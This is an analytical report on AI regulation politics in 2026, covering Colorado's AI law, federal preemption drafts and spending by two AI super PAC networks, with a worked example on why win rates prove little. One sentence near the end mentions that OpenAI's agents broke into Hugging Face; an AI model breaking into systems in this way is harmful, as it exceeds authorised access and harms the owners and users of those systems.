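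Opponents of state regulation may have had more success in Colorado. The state passed an AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused it.

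In Congress, the June draft limited preemption to laws on how companies develop AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). States would have remained free to regulate how people use it. An AI safety group still objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act is narrower still, with exceptions for protecting minors and for states' own purchases. Trahan, a Democrat, now wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules. Her party will control the House from January 2027.

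Developers have therefore failed to get the law they campaigned for, and those that wanted to escape California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act must still comply with both. But Congress has not imposed duties of its own on them. Congressional deadlock is therefore less of a loss for a company that wants no new rules than for one that wants a national standard.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two super PAC networks focused on AI spent heavily in the 2026 congressional elections.

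| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards and more room for states |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
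| Spending reported just after the vote | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected, at the same date | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. It was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents.

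Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First a few months later to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). By the end of June 2026, its parent organisation, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million at that point. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, which would imply a second gift of $20 million.

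Public First does not always back the candidate who wants the strictest rules. One of its committees spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina hold off a progressive primary challenger. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reported that both networks opposed progressives in Illinois who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology.

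Meta has its own committees, one of which aims partly to counter state regulation of AI. According to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, they had spent $1.9 million by late June, in state races in Texas and Illinois. Two of the committees, with $65 million between them, were dormant.

Super PACs must disclose their donors, but the nonprofits attached to both networks don't have to. Leading the Future told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it received $50.3 million from August to December 2025. NOTUS reported that the whole network, including its nonprofits, claimed to have raised $125 million in roughly the same period. The public therefore can't trace most of the difference to its donors.

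Public First's filings have a similar gap. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, about $19.5 million of it from other parts of the network (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not go towards elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift for one part of an organisation's work frees other money for the rest.

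The networks' totals also exceed what their committees have reported spending directly on candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts that network's direct spending at $37.3 million. For Public First, the figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC and those in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* add up to $26.4 million. The rest may include issue advertising and transfers to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53.

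### Why a high win rate proves little

NDTV Profit reported both win counts a few days after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, were still undecided. Leading the Future could therefore finish with as many as 43 wins, a success rate of 90%, compared with 59% for Public First.

These percentages depend mostly on which candidates each network chose. The table below uses invented odds to show how many candidates would win if the spending had no effect.

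| | Safe candidates | Candidates in close races | Expected winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, backing 48 | 40, each with a 97% chance | 8, each with a 30% chance | 38.8 + 2.4 = 41.2 |
| Network B, backing 17 | 5, each with a 95% chance | 12, each with a 45% chance | 4.75 + 5.4 = 10.2 |

Network A looks far more successful, although neither network changed any result. The real networks' money may have changed some results, but nobody can tell from the number of winners. A better test would compare each candidate's result with their odds of winning before the money arrived.

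Leading the Future favoured safe candidates. It backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Julia Letlow in Louisiana when they were already front-runners for Republican Senate nominations, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

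Spending in a safe district can still matter if it comes in time for the primary. In a reliably Republican seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, with mixed results. In Illinois, Melissa Bean won a crowded Democratic primary with about $1 million from AI groups. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his after Think Big spent over $1 million supporting him and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million opposing him.

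Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may also buy goodwill. Once in Congress, the new member might take the network's calls, even if the money won the candidate no extra votes.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He was far from the front of a crowded field, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

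By the June 2026 primary, Bores's race had become the most expensive contest between the two networks, though published totals differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's support at about $15 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, gives $8.3 million and the same $15 million. Sledge's total for both sides is $21.3 million, roughly $2 million less than the sum of either pair. The anonymous tracker's total was $18.9 million the day before the vote. Late filings probably explain part of the difference, and the totals may also cover different committees and payments.

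On any of these counts, Bores had more outside AI money behind him than against him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", and $8 million of attacks could have changed the result of such a close race. But he could just as well have finished further behind without the attention and the $15 million that the attacks helped bring him. Nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed away, so the result doesn't show whether the attacks hurt or helped him overall.

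Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't stop the district from choosing a supporter of regulation. Its campaign may have served as a warning to other legislators, but it also lost potential funding. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the race. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

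### South Carolina and the national swing

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, American Mission and a new committee called Building the Future spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks. Citation Needed later counted $5.2 million. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

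The network spent money because her seat had begun to look vulnerable, so her difficulties do not show that the money hurt her. Voters also had little chance to learn who was paying for some of the advertising. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the committee had reported no income by the end of September and began running advertisements only in October.

Democrats took both chambers of Congress and won Senate seats in five states that Trump had carried by more than ten points, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* attributes the swing to anger over the economy and Trump's war against Iran, which had sharply raised petrol prices. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said his party had won on "affordability".

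This swing explains much of both networks' results. Stan cites a Fortune analysis, which found that, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. In one Florida district, a Public First committee spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer during the primaries, while Think Big spent $310,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won in November. In Colorado, Public First's candidate Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had championed state AI laws, also won, so party predicts these two results better than AI policy does.

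Hostility to data centres also hurt candidates close to the industry. Voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. In a CNBC survey, 63% of voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of home. The backlash reached both parties, as Weigel had observed that August in *The year tech started losing* (2026). But voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily support safety tests on frontier models. Public First credited its own cause when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the victory owed a great deal to petrol and electricity prices.

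### Did the threat change how legislators behaved?

A large fund can influence legislators before it spends anything. If a senator thinks sponsoring an AI bill will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, she may decide not to sponsor it. Leading the Future still had $31 million at mid-year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It ended the election with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028.

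Critics believe the purpose was intimidation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the network wanted to scare legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Haworth was describing the network's motive rather than its results. The precedent usually cited is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's PAC. Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) asserts that cryptocurrency money in 2024 made Congress friendlier to that industry, but gives no evidence that separates the money's effect from that of Trump's victory. Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, but many more now have them about AI.

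Some politicians the network helped have taken positions it may not have wanted. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House races, called for "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than they fear super PACs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

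Public First also weakens the threat. A legislator who studies the Bores race will see $8 million spent attacking Bores, but also $15 million spent defending him. Wiener and Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws, are going to Congress with Public First's help.

However, opponents of regulation need only 41 of the Senate's 100 members to block most bills, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes". If the network's spending led even a few senators to stay quiet, that could have mattered far more than any seat it won.

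There is no known published study of whether this happened. Researchers could compare legislators who had reason to fear the network with similar legislators who did not, before and after it attacked Bores. A simple comparison over time would be misleading, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after his defeat and made AI bills more popular. Suppose the share of members sponsoring such a bill rose from 10% to 25% among those retiring, but only from 10% to 15% among those facing a primary. The threat might then have reduced sponsorship among members facing a primary by ten percentage points, even though sponsorship rose in both groups. Researchers would still need to rule out other differences between the groups, such as retiring members caring less about donors of every kind.

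Congressional staff could provide more direct evidence by describing, in confidence, which bills their employers dropped and why. Votes in the new Congress will also be useful, especially on whether a federal law should let states set stricter rules. But a vote that pleases a donor doesn't prove that the donor's money caused it. For example, Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his California primary as a proven champion of its agenda, but he had been working on preemption before it helped him.
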